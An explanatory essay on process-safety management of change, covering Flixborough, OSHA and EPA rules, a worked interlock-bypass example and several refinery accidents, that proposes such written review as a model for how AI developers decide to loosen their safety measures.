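# Management of change from process safety as a model for loosening AI safeguards

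## What is management of change, and why compare it with loosening AI safeguards?

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure that chemical plants follow before they change their equipment, materials or ways of working. Someone writes down the proposed change and the reason for it, colleagues look for ways it could cause harm, and an authorized person approves or rejects it. The procedure arose from accidents in which a small change that seemed sensible made a safe plant dangerous. AI developers also change their safety measures, sometimes by loosening them, and outsiders often cannot tell why they did so or whether they were right to.

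### The Flixborough bypass

The best known of these accidents happened at Flixborough, in the east of England, on 1 June 1974. Nypro made caprolactam there, the raw material for a kind of nylon. One section of the works passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and about 8.8 kg/cm², nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. On the evening of 27 March 1974, workers found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long in its shell. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and start up again.

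*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official inquiry, shows how little engineering went into that pipe. The openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg, and it hung between two bellows (flexible joints that let pipework expand). The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Someone checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind could hold the pressure, but nobody worked out that in a bent pipe the pressure would push on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes and shear them sideways. Nobody consulted the British Standard, or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against this arrangement without proper support.

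The team then tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm². The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², and a test to the British Standard would have exceeded that pressure. The inquiry judged that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster.

The plant restarted on 1 April, and the bypass worked without trouble for two months. Then, on a Saturday afternoon during another start-up, the bypass ruptured, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more. It would have killed many more on an ordinary working day. Some experts argued at the hearings that a smaller pipe nearby had failed first. The inquiry examined that theory at length and rejected it because it depended on a series of improbable events.

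The Department of Employment inquiry found Nypro "very safety conscious" and cleared everyone of knowingly taking a hazardous course. But it also found that people wanted to resume production so much that they mistook a hard engineering problem for a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left early in the year, and nobody on site had both the mechanical training and the standing to insist on a proper check. An obligation to stop and ask might have helped more than better motives would have.

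The bypass also made existing practices unsafe. At least one operator routinely let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² during start-up before venting it. This was harmless in the plant as designed, because the safety valves would open at 11, but with the bypass in place the pipe could burst well below that. Engineers call the documented assumptions and limits behind a judgment of safety the design basis. Nobody knew that the plant's design basis no longer held, and the inquiry refused to blame the operators.

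The crack also began with a change that nobody had thought through. Staff had used cooling water to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water corroded the steel. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an anniversary article in the trade magazine The Chemical Engineer, uses this example to warn that companies too often treat MOC as a matter for engineers and overlook changes that start elsewhere.

### From the inquiry to a legal duty

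The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that a competent person inspect pressure systems after any significant modification, before they went back into use. Neither recommendation amounts to a written approval procedure, but IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, now draws a lesson that comes close to one: every plant modification should go through a rigorous safety, engineering and technical review. Engineers Ireland, the professional body for Irish engineers of all kinds, traces MOC to Flixborough and then to Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988.

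In the United States, the push for regulation came largely from two chemical releases. A release of toxic gas in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and a release in West Virginia injured 135 people the next year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, concluded that its existing rules dealt mostly with routine exposure to chemicals and did not cover the precautions that prevent a catastrophe. It proposed a new standard in July 1990. That November, Congress made such a standard mandatory and required it to include written procedures for managing change.

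OSHA issued its rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, in 1992. In explaining it, the agency called management of change one of the most important parts of a safety programme, because many of the incidents it had reviewed followed a change to the process, and gave Flixborough as an example. An earlier OSHA report had found that rules specifying equipment in detail tend to freeze technology, and the agency chose instead to regulate how companies manage their hazards. This is a large part of the appeal of management of change for AI, where any rule about particular equipment would be out of date within months.

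Process safety is the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions from hazardous processes, as distinct from everyday workplace safety, such as hard hats and exposure limits. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines management of change (MOC) as a review and authorization of proposed adjustments to a facility's design, operations, organization or activities before anyone makes them. The aim, according to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, is to ensure that nobody introduces an unforeseen hazard or "unknowingly" increases an existing one. This still allows a plant to accept more risk knowingly.

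A replacement in kind, one that meets the existing design specification, needs no MOC review. Nearly every other change does, and the scope of MOC has widened over time. After two accidents in the United States in 1998, CSB's *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, urged companies to apply MOC to operational deviations and variances (approved departures from a normal procedure) as well as to planned changes. By 2023, MOC was part of all process safety regulations, according to AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023), a one-page bulletin for plant workers.

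### Safeguards, frameworks and relaxations

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, mentions user monitoring and classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous requests or answers. Safeguards also include limits on who may use a model and security around its weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. An evaluation requirement is a developer's own rule that it must test a model for some dangerous ability at set times or before set steps, such as a public release.

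Developers collect such rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what protections they will apply. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal framework as one that works by if-then rules: if a measure of danger reaches a given level, the protections must reach a matching one. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

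A relaxation is any change that removes, narrows, delays or makes optional a safeguard or an evaluation requirement. For example, a developer might raise the score at which its filter blocks questions about viruses because the filter turns away too many biology students. It might start testing its models for hacking ability every six months after promising to do so every three. Or, having promised to guard its model weights against theft by any employee, it might exclude employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic made a similar change in 2025. The people who make such changes may see them as tuning or tidying up.

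### Why weakening is hard to see

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no harm has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made them more willing to accept it. But when accidents are rare, a period without one proves very little. Flixborough fits this pattern only partly, because the engineers there never realized that they had departed from a standard, but the bypass did operate for a time without an accident. One witness saw the pipe lift slightly off its supports under pressure, and nobody thought anything was wrong.

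An AI developer could slide in the same way. If it loosens a filter in March and nothing bad has happened by June, the next loosening is easier to argue for. It is hard to know from outside how often this happens. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened between versions without clear justification. They point out that without change logs and stated reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, which makes it hard to spot a departure from the standard.

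In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in how companies govern themselves. They used public documents to describe a generic AI developer and asked, for each safety decision, who makes it and how that person learns whether it is working. The documents name the controls that enforce policies, such as access limits and sandboxes (restricted environments for running AI agents), but not who writes the policy behind each control. As a result, nobody in the published structure watches for cumulative drift, and code review, the only later check, judges each change by itself. The team also found a named role that can expand a deployment but none that can shrink it. They acknowledge that companies may well have such people and not disclose them.

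The idea examined here is that a written review before each relaxation of a safeguard would make gradual weakening visible and contestable. The record would include the change and the reason for it. A colleague could then show that the reason was mistaken before the change was made, or a regulator could do so afterwards, if the regulator can see the record.

Ten small relaxations could each pass a fair review and still add up to something that no reviewer would have approved all at once. Process-safety engineers call this creeping change. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2024), a trade-press article, uses the same term for the slow deterioration of equipment, which is even harder to catch because the review procedure starts only when someone proposes a change. Change records help with the accumulation of small relaxations only if each reviewer also reads the records of earlier changes.

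Loosening a safeguard can still be the right decision. A badly calibrated filter can block thousands of harmless questions for every dangerous one, and a test can take weeks of work and no longer measure anything useful. MOC allows such changes and governs how people decide on them. OSHA itself loosened a requirement, probably rightly, while writing the 1992 rule. The draft required employers to correct any equipment outside acceptable limits before further use. Several companies objected that this would force hurried shutdowns, and that shutting down and restarting a plant is itself dangerous. OSHA agreed, and allowed correction "in a safe and timely manner" where the employer took the necessary steps to keep operation safe in the meantime. The published rule includes the objections and OSHA's reasoning, so anyone can review the decision.

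### What others have proposed for AI

Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for AI companies to adopt the chemical industry's procedure. Existing work is more general. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for borrowing tried and tested risk management from other industries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that emerging safety practices at AI companies often diverge from established risk management, or may even undermine it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) comes closest in wording, with a step called "Monitoring & Change Management", but it describes this step as continuous monitoring and risk management after deployment, which is much broader than deciding whether to weaken a safeguard.

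The change logs that Stelling and colleagues find missing are closer to MOC in substance, but a company can write a log entry after making a decision, whereas MOC requires the reasoning beforehand. Carlucci and colleagues borrow directly from older safety-critical industries, but only methods for finding hazards. They considered HAZOP, the hazard and operability study that chemical engineers commonly use, but decided against it because it assumes a process with well-defined parts and a clear design intent. If they are right, an AI developer could copy a chemical plant's approval form and still lack a good method for completing the section on what might go wrong.

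## What does a management-of-change procedure require, step by step?

The main American rule on management of change is paragraph (l) of OSHA's 1992 standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119(l)), and it has fewer than 200 words. The standard applies to processes that hold a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts retail sites, oil and gas drilling, and flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurized storage tanks. The standard was due to take effect in May 1992, but OSHA delayed paragraph (l) and three others until August while it considered petitions about them.

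### The text of paragraph (l)

OSHA requires employers to write and follow procedures for managing changes to a process, whether in its chemicals, its technology, its equipment or the way people run it. The duty extends to the buildings and containers that hold the process, if altering them would affect it. The procedures must ensure that someone addresses five matters before any change:

- the technical basis for the change
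- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- authorization requirements

The technical basis is the engineering reason for making the change and for expecting it to work. OSHA does not define the phrase, so one plant might accept "the sensor is unreliable" while another would ask for the fault history and a wiring diagram. The time period matters because a change that is tolerable for three days can be dangerous over a year, and a temporary change without an end date can easily last that long.

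Before starting up the process or the affected part of it, the employer must inform and train the operators, along with any maintenance and contract workers whose jobs the change affects. The employer must also update any plant design records or operating procedures that the change makes out of date.

The rule exempts replacements in kind, so a plant can replace a worn valve without review if the new one meets the same specification for size, material and pressure rating. A plant needs some exemption like this, or it would have to review every new gasket. But if the specification is incomplete, an important change can go unreviewed. For example, if it omits whether the valve should close or stay open when the power fails, the plant could replace a valve that closes with one that stays open, without any review.

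### What OSHA leaves to the employer

Paragraph (l) requires employers to address the safety impact of a change but doesn't specify a method for assessing it. For the periodic study of a whole process, OSHA lists six acceptable methods, allows equivalents, and specifies who must be on the team. These requirements don't apply to the review of a single change, so a paragraph written by one engineer might be enough if it honestly addressed the question. CSB recommends using "appropriate hazard analysis techniques" and matching the depth of analysis to the degree of risk, but it investigates accidents and has no power to regulate.

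The employer also decides who approves a change. OSHA does not forbid the person who wants the change from approving it. It sets no level of risk above which the employer must refuse, and it does not require anyone to consider alternatives, such as shutting down until a part arrives.

OSHA's list of changes that trigger a review does not include organizational change. If a plant cuts its night shift from three operators to two, fewer people are available to respond to an alarm, but the manager could argue that no review is required because the chemicals, technology, equipment and written procedures have not changed. Accident investigators have since pressed OSHA to close this gap.

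The most surprising omission from paragraph (l) is any express requirement to write down each review or keep the record for a set time, although employers must have written procedures. Elsewhere in the standard, OSHA requires employers to keep hazard analyses for the life of the process, incident reports for five years, and the two most recent audit reports. In practice, an employer without a form would struggle to prove to an inspector that it had addressed the five matters, and OSHA included a sample "Request for Change Form" in a guidance booklet. Still, a company that copied only the words of paragraph (l) could end up with a review procedure but few records of its reviews.

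OSHA's process safety standard gives employees and their representatives, but not the public, a right of access to hazard analyses and "all other information required to be developed under this standard". That probably includes the record of a change, though the standard does not name such records.

### A 72-hour bypass, from request to closure

An invented example shows how a careful plant might fill these gaps. A pressurized vessel for liquid propane has a total volume of 100 cubic metres. A pump fills it at 15 cubic metres an hour, and the operators normally stop the pump at 70 cubic metres. If they forget, a switch closes the feed valve at 85. Engineers call this kind of automatic cut-off an interlock.

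This week the switch has tripped four times with the vessel half full, and each false trip has forced a shutdown of the equipment upstream. A new switch will take three days to arrive. The maintenance supervisor asks to bypass the interlock for 72 hours by wiring around the switch, so that the feed valve stays open regardless of the level in the vessel.

**Screening.** Someone first decides whether the request needs a review. Fitting an identical switch would be a replacement in kind, which needs none. A bypass does need one because it removes a protection that the vessel's design includes, and CSB gives a bypassed interlock as an example of the physical alterations that companies already put through MOC. The supervisor then writes down the technical basis for the bypass, including the dates of the four false trips, hand measurements showing that the level was normal each time, and a diagram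 of the proposed wiring. The supervisor should also explain why the plant can't stop filling the vessel for three days, since the request may well go no further if it can.

**Hazard review.** The team now looks for ways the bypass could cause harm. Three common methods differ mainly in how much structure they impose.

In a what-if review, people who know the process ask what would happen if, for example, the operator were called away during filling, the pump ran faster than usual, or the bypass were still in place when the next shift started. They then follow up the answers. The method is quick and suits a small change, but the results depend heavily on who is in the room and what occurs to them.

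A checklist is a set of questions written in advance, usually based on past accidents and standards. One question might be whether a change affects alarms, emergency shutdown or the relief valve, which opens to let out excess pressure. With a good checklist, even a tired team will probably remember the relief valve. But a checklist is much less useful for finding hazards its writers never encountered. Many teams therefore work through a checklist and then ask what-if questions, a combination that OSHA lists as a separate method.

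A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a more systematic way to look for hazards. The team divides the process into sections and states what each is supposed to do, such as "fill the vessel to 70 cubic metres at 15 an hour". It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level, pressure and temperature. For each combination that makes sense, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and existing protections, then considers whether those protections are enough.

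The important combination here is "more level". The pump might keep running because an operator is distracted or the gauge has stuck. Once the vessel is full of liquid, the pressure will climb until the relief valve opens and releases propane, which will boil into a flammable cloud. On paper, bypassing the interlock leaves three of the four protections: the control-room gauge, a high-level alarm and the relief valve. The drawings show that the gauge and the alarm take their readings from the same sensor, so a single stuck sensor would disable both. The design file shows that engineers sized the relief valve for vapour because they assumed the interlock would keep the vessel from filling with liquid, so the valve may not be adequate without it. The review therefore finds that the bypass may leave the plant relying on a single sensor.

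HAZOP takes the most time, and a plant would rarely do a full one for a three-day bypass. It also requires defined sections and intended values, so that reviewers can look for deviations from those values. This requirement discouraged Carlucci and colleagues from using it for AI developers. OSHA's remaining methods are failure mode and effects analysis, in which reviewers examine how each component could fail and what would follow, and fault tree analysis, in which they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

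**Interim protections.** The team proposes to stop filling at 55 cubic metres instead of 70. If the pump kept running past that point at 15 cubic metres an hour, the vessel would be full in three hours instead of two. During filling, one operator with no other duties will read a separate gauge on the vessel every 15 minutes and compare it with the control room's reading. If the two disagree, the operator will stop the pump without asking anyone. Nobody will fill the vessel during a shift change.

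These measures partly replace an automatic device with a person, who will be less reliable over a long period, so they justify a bypass of 72 hours but not one of six months. OSHA's five matters do not include interim protections by name, so the employer has to add them to its own form. The new stopping point and the extra readings also count as changes to operating procedures and belong in a written temporary instruction.

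**Approval.** The CSB advises companies to authorize changes "at a level commensurate with risks and hazards". A shift supervisor might approve a temporary hose for cooling water. Bypassing the last automatic protection on a propane vessel should require approval from someone more senior, perhaps the operations manager, and an instrument engineer should confirm the technical basis. The supervisor who has lost four half-days of production this week should not decide alone. The approver can reject the request, shorten the period or require stronger protection.

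**Pre-startup safety review.** An electrician fits the bypass while the feed is off. Before filling resumes, a reviewer checks that the work matches what the manager approved. For a modified facility, OSHA requires this review to confirm that the equipment meets its design specifications, adequate procedures are in place, the employer has met the MOC requirements, and every operator involved has finished training. Here the reviewer would confirm that the electrician has bypassed only the right switch, the separate gauge works, and all three shifts know the new limit.

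OSHA requires this review only when a modification is "significant enough to require a change in the process safety information", which is the plant's record of its chemicals, technology and equipment. That record must include safety systems such as interlocks. OSHA does not say whether a temporary change to one counts. One could argue that a 72-hour bypass changes the record, or that the record stays correct because the interlock will be restored. The review would take perhaps half an hour, so a sensible plant would do it either way.

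**Restoration and closure.** The new switch arrives after 50 hours. If it meets the specification, fitting it is a replacement in kind and needs no separate review. A technician removes the bypass, simulates a high level and checks that the feed valve closes. The supervisor withdraws the temporary instruction, tells the next shift that the normal limit of 70 applies again, and records the test result on the form. The manager closes the change only after these steps are complete, because closing it on a promise to remove the bypass later would leave no check that someone does so.

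If the switch has not arrived by hour 72, the approval expires, and the plant must stop filling or request another. The second request deserves careful review because the first review relied on operators paying close attention for three days. Managers who routinely extend such approvals contribute to creeping change.

### Temporary changes, variances and emergencies

The bypass is a temporary change, which the employer approves for a fixed period. OSHA does not use the term "temporary change" in paragraph (l), but it requires management-of-change procedures to address the necessary time period. It separately requires operating procedures to cover "temporary operations". OSHA sets no maximum length or rule on extensions and does not mention restoration, so the employer decides all three.

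A variance is a departure from the normal way of running equipment, though the equipment itself may stay the same. An operator might want to fill the propane vessel at night when the written procedure allows filling only by day. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, which AIChE formed in 1985 to publish technical advice on preventing major accidents, gives the fullest guidance on variances. Its 1989 guidelines, which CSB reproduces in part, state that situations will arise that nobody foresaw when writing the procedures. They advise companies to handle these with a variance procedure or to build the same controls into another system, such as MOC.

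According to these guidelines, a request for a variance should explain the planned deviation and why it is necessary, and cover the safety, health and environmental considerations, the control measures and the duration. A "suitable level of management", depending on the risks, should then approve it, and the company should document it so that everyone affected understands exactly which departure is allowed. This is in some ways a better template than OSHA's later federal rule because it explicitly includes control measures and requires documentation of each variance. It also includes "acceptance of the risks", so the approver has to acknowledge that some risk remains, whereas OSHA's "authorization requirements" could mean much less.

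A variance procedure only helps if people notice when they are about to depart from normal practice. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) therefore advises companies to set well-defined limits for common tasks and train workers to recognize when an operation is moving outside those limits. For example, an operator who does not know that a vessel's limit is 70 cubic metres has no reason to ask permission before going to 80.

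Emergencies are harder, because paragraph (l) requires the employer to address its five matters "prior to any change" and makes no exception for urgent ones. OSHA also requires written procedures for emergency shutdown and emergency operations, so an operator who follows them is carrying out an existing procedure and doesn't need an MOC. The problem arises when an emergency requires something nobody has planned, such as a temporary clamp on a leaking pipe.

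Company procedures commonly allow a shorter route for emergencies. The person on site describes the change to an authorized manager by telephone, they discuss the obvious hazards, and the manager approves or refuses. The full review and paperwork follow within a day or so. This keeps a second person in the decision, but it is easy to abuse because nearly every production problem feels urgent to the people dealing with it. CSB noted that neither of the 1998 accidents behind its bulletin involved an emergency that required rapid decisions. In both cases there was time to investigate properly. The procedure should therefore define emergencies narrowly, and someone should check later how often people used the shorter route.

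### Why MOC cannot work alone

The reviewers of the propane bypass found the problem with the relief valve because somebody had recorded why it was that size. OSHA requires employers to write down this kind of information before they analyse a process for hazards. It includes safe upper and lower limits for things like temperature and pressure, the consequences of departing from those limits, and the design basis of the relief system. Without it, a reviewer has little to compare a change with. At Flixborough nobody recorded a lower maximum pressure after fitting the bypass pipe.

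Employers must also carry out a process hazard analysis, a study of the whole process using one of the methods above. The team must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee with experience of that particular process, and someone who knows the method. They must consider earlier incidents, human factors and what happens when protections fail. At least every five years, a team must update the analysis and confirm that it matches the current process. OSHA requires people to look at all the changes since the last study together only at this update, so a plant can approve hundreds of changes before anyone has to consider their combined effect.

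Audits check whether the employer follows the procedure. At least every three years, the employer must audit its compliance and certify that it has done so. The audit must include at least one person who knows the process. The employer must then respond to each finding and document that it has corrected any deficiencies. A useful audit would compare the plant with its paperwork by looking for switches that were bypassed without a form. OSHA lets the employer's own staff do the audit, so an employer with a bad procedure may judge it adequate.

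Employers must also certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate, which gives them a chance to find temporary instructions that somebody forgot to withdraw. Within 48 hours, they must begin investigating any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. A near miss after a change is some of the best evidence of whether the review of that change was adequate.

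### The EPA rule and European law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own management-of-change rule, 40 CFR 68.75. Its text, in the government's online eCFR (*Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*), repeats OSHA's five matters word for word, along with the exemption for replacements in kind. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of EPA's chemical-accident rules by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, traces the agency's strictest set of requirements to 1996 and to OSHA's standard.

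OSHA defines a catastrophic release by the danger to employees in the workplace, while EPA defines it by the danger to public health and the environment. A plant under both rules can use one form, but its reviewers presumably have to consider dangers outside the plant, such as to a nearby school, as well as dangers to its workers.

EPA also sets stricter requirements for riskier processes. A process can qualify for the lightest set, Program 1, if it has had no release with serious effects off the site in the past five years and its worst-case release would not reach the public. MOC is part of Program 3, which covers processes under OSHA's standard and those in certain industries, such as oil refining. Processes in between can follow a simpler set of prevention steps that leaves out the MOC section, 68.75.

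Plants sometimes remove leak-detection equipment when a storm or flood is imminent, because leaving it in place would be unsafe. A 2024 addition to the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires them to document these removals, which are close to a loosening of safeguards.

European major-hazard law has some of the same origins. The European Economic Community wrote its first Seveso Directive after several large accidents in the 1970s, and OSHA named Flixborough among them. The current directive, from 2012, requires operators to have procedures for planning modifications as part of a wider safety management system. It also involves the regulator much earlier than American law does. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety documents, update them where necessary, and tell the authorities about any updates before making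 the modification. The most hazardous sites must also submit a safety report showing that they have identified their major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them. Britain has kept similar duties in its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. By contrast, OSHA's rule lets an employer approve and carry out even a large change without telling the agency, and an inspector may see the record only years later or after an accident.

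### Revisions in progress

Neither American MOC rule is about to change much, but EPA is trying to loosen several of the duties around its own. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February 2026, would undo much of what the agency added two years earlier. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency issued new requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, then rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. Throughout this period, eCFR records amendments to the sections on hazard analysis and audits but none to section 68.75, EPA's MOC rule.

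The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) describes the main proposals, which do not include a change to the MOC section. Some of them would still affect how much an outsider could learn about a plant's decisions. Plants would no longer have to document why they declined recommendations from a hazard analysis, or the technical basis for the engineering standards they rely on. The separate duty to document how they resolved each recommendation comes from older text that EPA shares with OSHA. If that duty survives, a record could show that a plant had rejected a recommended safeguard without showing why.

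EPA would also cut back outside audits. Under the 2024 amendments, a plant that has had a serious enough accident must hire an independent auditor for its next compliance audit, and the auditor's staff may not take a job with the plant's owner for at least two years afterwards. Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply. Spencer Fane reports that EPA has proposed either dropping the requirement or limiting it to plants with two accidents in five years.

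EPA justifies the proposal partly by citing a lack of specific data showing that the current rule reduces accidental releases. Major accidents are rare and most of the 2024 requirements are not yet due, so data on their effects could hardly exist, though it is reasonable to ask for such evidence for any safety rule. The agency estimates that the proposal would save more than $230 million a year. It received about 31,000 comments, and Spencer Fane expects a final rule in late 2026. Until then, the existing requirements apply.

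OSHA has been considering a revision of its standard but has shown little progress. *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025), a summary by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, reported that the agency had moved the project to its list of long-term actions. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported that the next agenda came out on 3 July 2026, and *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno, still has the project on that list. OSHA does not expect to take new regulatory action on such projects within 12 months, so paragraph (l) will probably keep its present wording, including its gaps, until at least mid-2027.

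## What happened at plants where a change was never reviewed?

The duty in paragraph (l) begins only when someone realizes they are about to change something. At Flixborough everyone knew they were fitting a new pipe, but in most of the accidents below, people thought they were clearing a blockage, tracing a fault, finding office space or balancing a budget, and few thought to ask for a review.

The accounts of Anacortes and Baltimore come from CSB's 2001 bulletin. CSB warns that its bulletins do not cover every cause of an accident, so the bulletin's claims about what would have prevented these two deserve a little more caution than those in CSB's full reports on Kuraray and Texas City.

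### Emptying a coke drum at Anacortes

A delayed coker is a refinery unit that turns heavy, tar-like oil into gasoline and fuel oil. The residue collects in drums several storeys high and hardens into coke, a solid like coal. Operators normally inject steam, which opens channels through the hot mass and drives off vapours. They then cool the mass with water, open the drum and cut out the coke.

On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was 7% full. The power came back after two hours, but the refinery had no steam for another ten. By then the oil in the feed pipe had begun to set, and the operators could not get steam into the drum by the usual route.

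The plant had no written procedure for a partly filled drum. After a similar interruption in 1996, workers had cooled such a drum with water and opened it, and a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for the next time, but nobody finished writing them.

The process supervisor remembered the 1996 accident and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he met the operators, with no engineer present, to decide how to empty it. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was wary of repeating the accident. They decided that the drum was safe to open if they first injected some steam through a hose, but probably very little steam got in.

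They took sensible precautions against the dangers they had thought of. They expected tar to drain out, so they limited the number of people present. They worried about toxic vapour, so the workers who unbolted the drum wore breathing apparatus. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, hot petroleum vapour rushed out and burst into flames, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers.

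The sensors had correctly measured the temperature at the wall. The material there had cooled, but it insulated the core, where the remaining heat kept breaking down the oil and built up a pocket of hot, pressurized liquid. According to CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool on its own. The crew opened it about 37 hours after the power failed.

CSB concluded that a team with experience of operations, safety and engineering calculations could have avoided the accident. This seems right, since a single engineer with a calculator might have been enough. But the supervisor had no obvious reason to call one, because nobody was installing equipment or rewriting a procedure. From his point of view, he was just finishing a shutdown that the storm had started, so CSB urged companies to extend MOC to deviations. The missing procedure from 1996 would also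 have helped, because opening the drum any other way would have been an obvious departure from it.

### Clearing a blocked reactor in Baltimore

About three months before an explosion on 13 October 1998, the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore made a planned change to one of its reactors. It stopped adding the catalyst aluminium chloride and instead added powdered aluminium, which formed the catalyst inside the vessel. The powder was denser, and at first the staff fed in too much of it for the agitator to handle. The aluminium settled into a sludge that blocked the bottom outlet. CSB does not say whether anyone had reviewed the change.

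High-pressure nitrogen and several hours of flushing with oil both failed to clear the blockage. A chemist then mixed a sample of the sludge with water, which produced heat and a white gas, but he still judged water a suitable solvent. An engineer estimated how much energy the whole mass could release, and together they recommended adding water at a ratio of eight to one, as fast as possible, so that the excess water would absorb the heat.

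The laboratory test was a poor guide to what would happen in the reactor, because gas could escape freely in the laboratory, while the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more of the reactive material. The plan also required someone to add the water quickly and continuously, because a slow or interrupted flow could release a lot of heat with too little water to absorb it.

When the staff added the water, the temperature reading in the control room rose only 5 to 10°C. The chemist and the engineer saw the reading settle and went home for the night. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not measure the temperature of the sludge.

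The shift supervisor then telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and suggested a short burst of steam through the bottom nozzle. The process supervisor agreed. The shift supervisor left a one-line instruction to clear the blockage with steam and spoke briefly to his replacement, who didn't realize that he meant only a short burst. An operator turned on a continuous flow of steam, which reacted with the sludge, and the reactor exploded minutes later. Nobody was standing near the reactor, but two employees and a contractor suffered burns, another contractor injured his back in a fall, and the damage came to about $13 million.

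This plant had done far more analysis than the crew at Anacortes, and its supervisors even gave an approval of sorts by telephone. But they approved the use of steam, which the chemist and the engineer hadn't studied; their analysis was of water. The CSB suggests that a technical manager with a duty to approve the procedure might have noticed its faults. That would have worked only if somebody had also recognized the steam as a new change that needed its own approval.

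### The disabled interlock at Kuraray

Operators at Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, disabled a reactor's safety interlock during a start-up in May 2018, according to CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022). The plant makes a plastic from ethylene, a flammable gas. The interlock would have sent more chilled liquid through a heat exchanger once the pressure reached 640 pounds per square inch (psi), which would have helped lower the pressure. The operators were starting up the reactor after a maintenance shutdown and had trouble transferring methanol out of it, because a manual valve that should have been open was closed. They disabled the interlock while they looked for the fault, then continued the start-up without it.

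Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks, but the operators did not use it, and no review took place. OSHA cited the company for this under paragraph (l). Kuraray settled in 2020 without admitting a violation and told OSHA that it had corrected the problem. The imaginary propane bypass could not have gone ahead without a review.

Operators could in practice switch off that safeguard without permission, but they needed permission to use another, an emergency valve that could send gas from the reactor to a flare to be burned safely. To open the valve, an operator had to fill out a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock. A 2015 study of the plant's hazards had recommended making the valve open automatically at high pressure. Kuraray planned to do this before the 2018 start-up, then postponed it to 2019. Postponing a safeguard is easy to overlook as a change because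 the plant looks the same afterwards.

Several other changes contributed to the accident. Work on a new refrigeration system had left chilled liquid circulating much earlier in the start-up than usual, so some of the ethylene condensed and ran into the reactor as a cold liquid. Nobody noticed the low temperature for eight hours. Kuraray had disabled the reactor's low-temperature alarms, which were set at 25°F and 20°F, as part of an effort to manage its alarms better. The company had good reason to want fewer alarms, since its operators were still receiving about 160 an hour on the morning of the fire. An AI developer might loosen a filter for much the same reason, and it too would have to check whether the change would remove the only warning of a problem.

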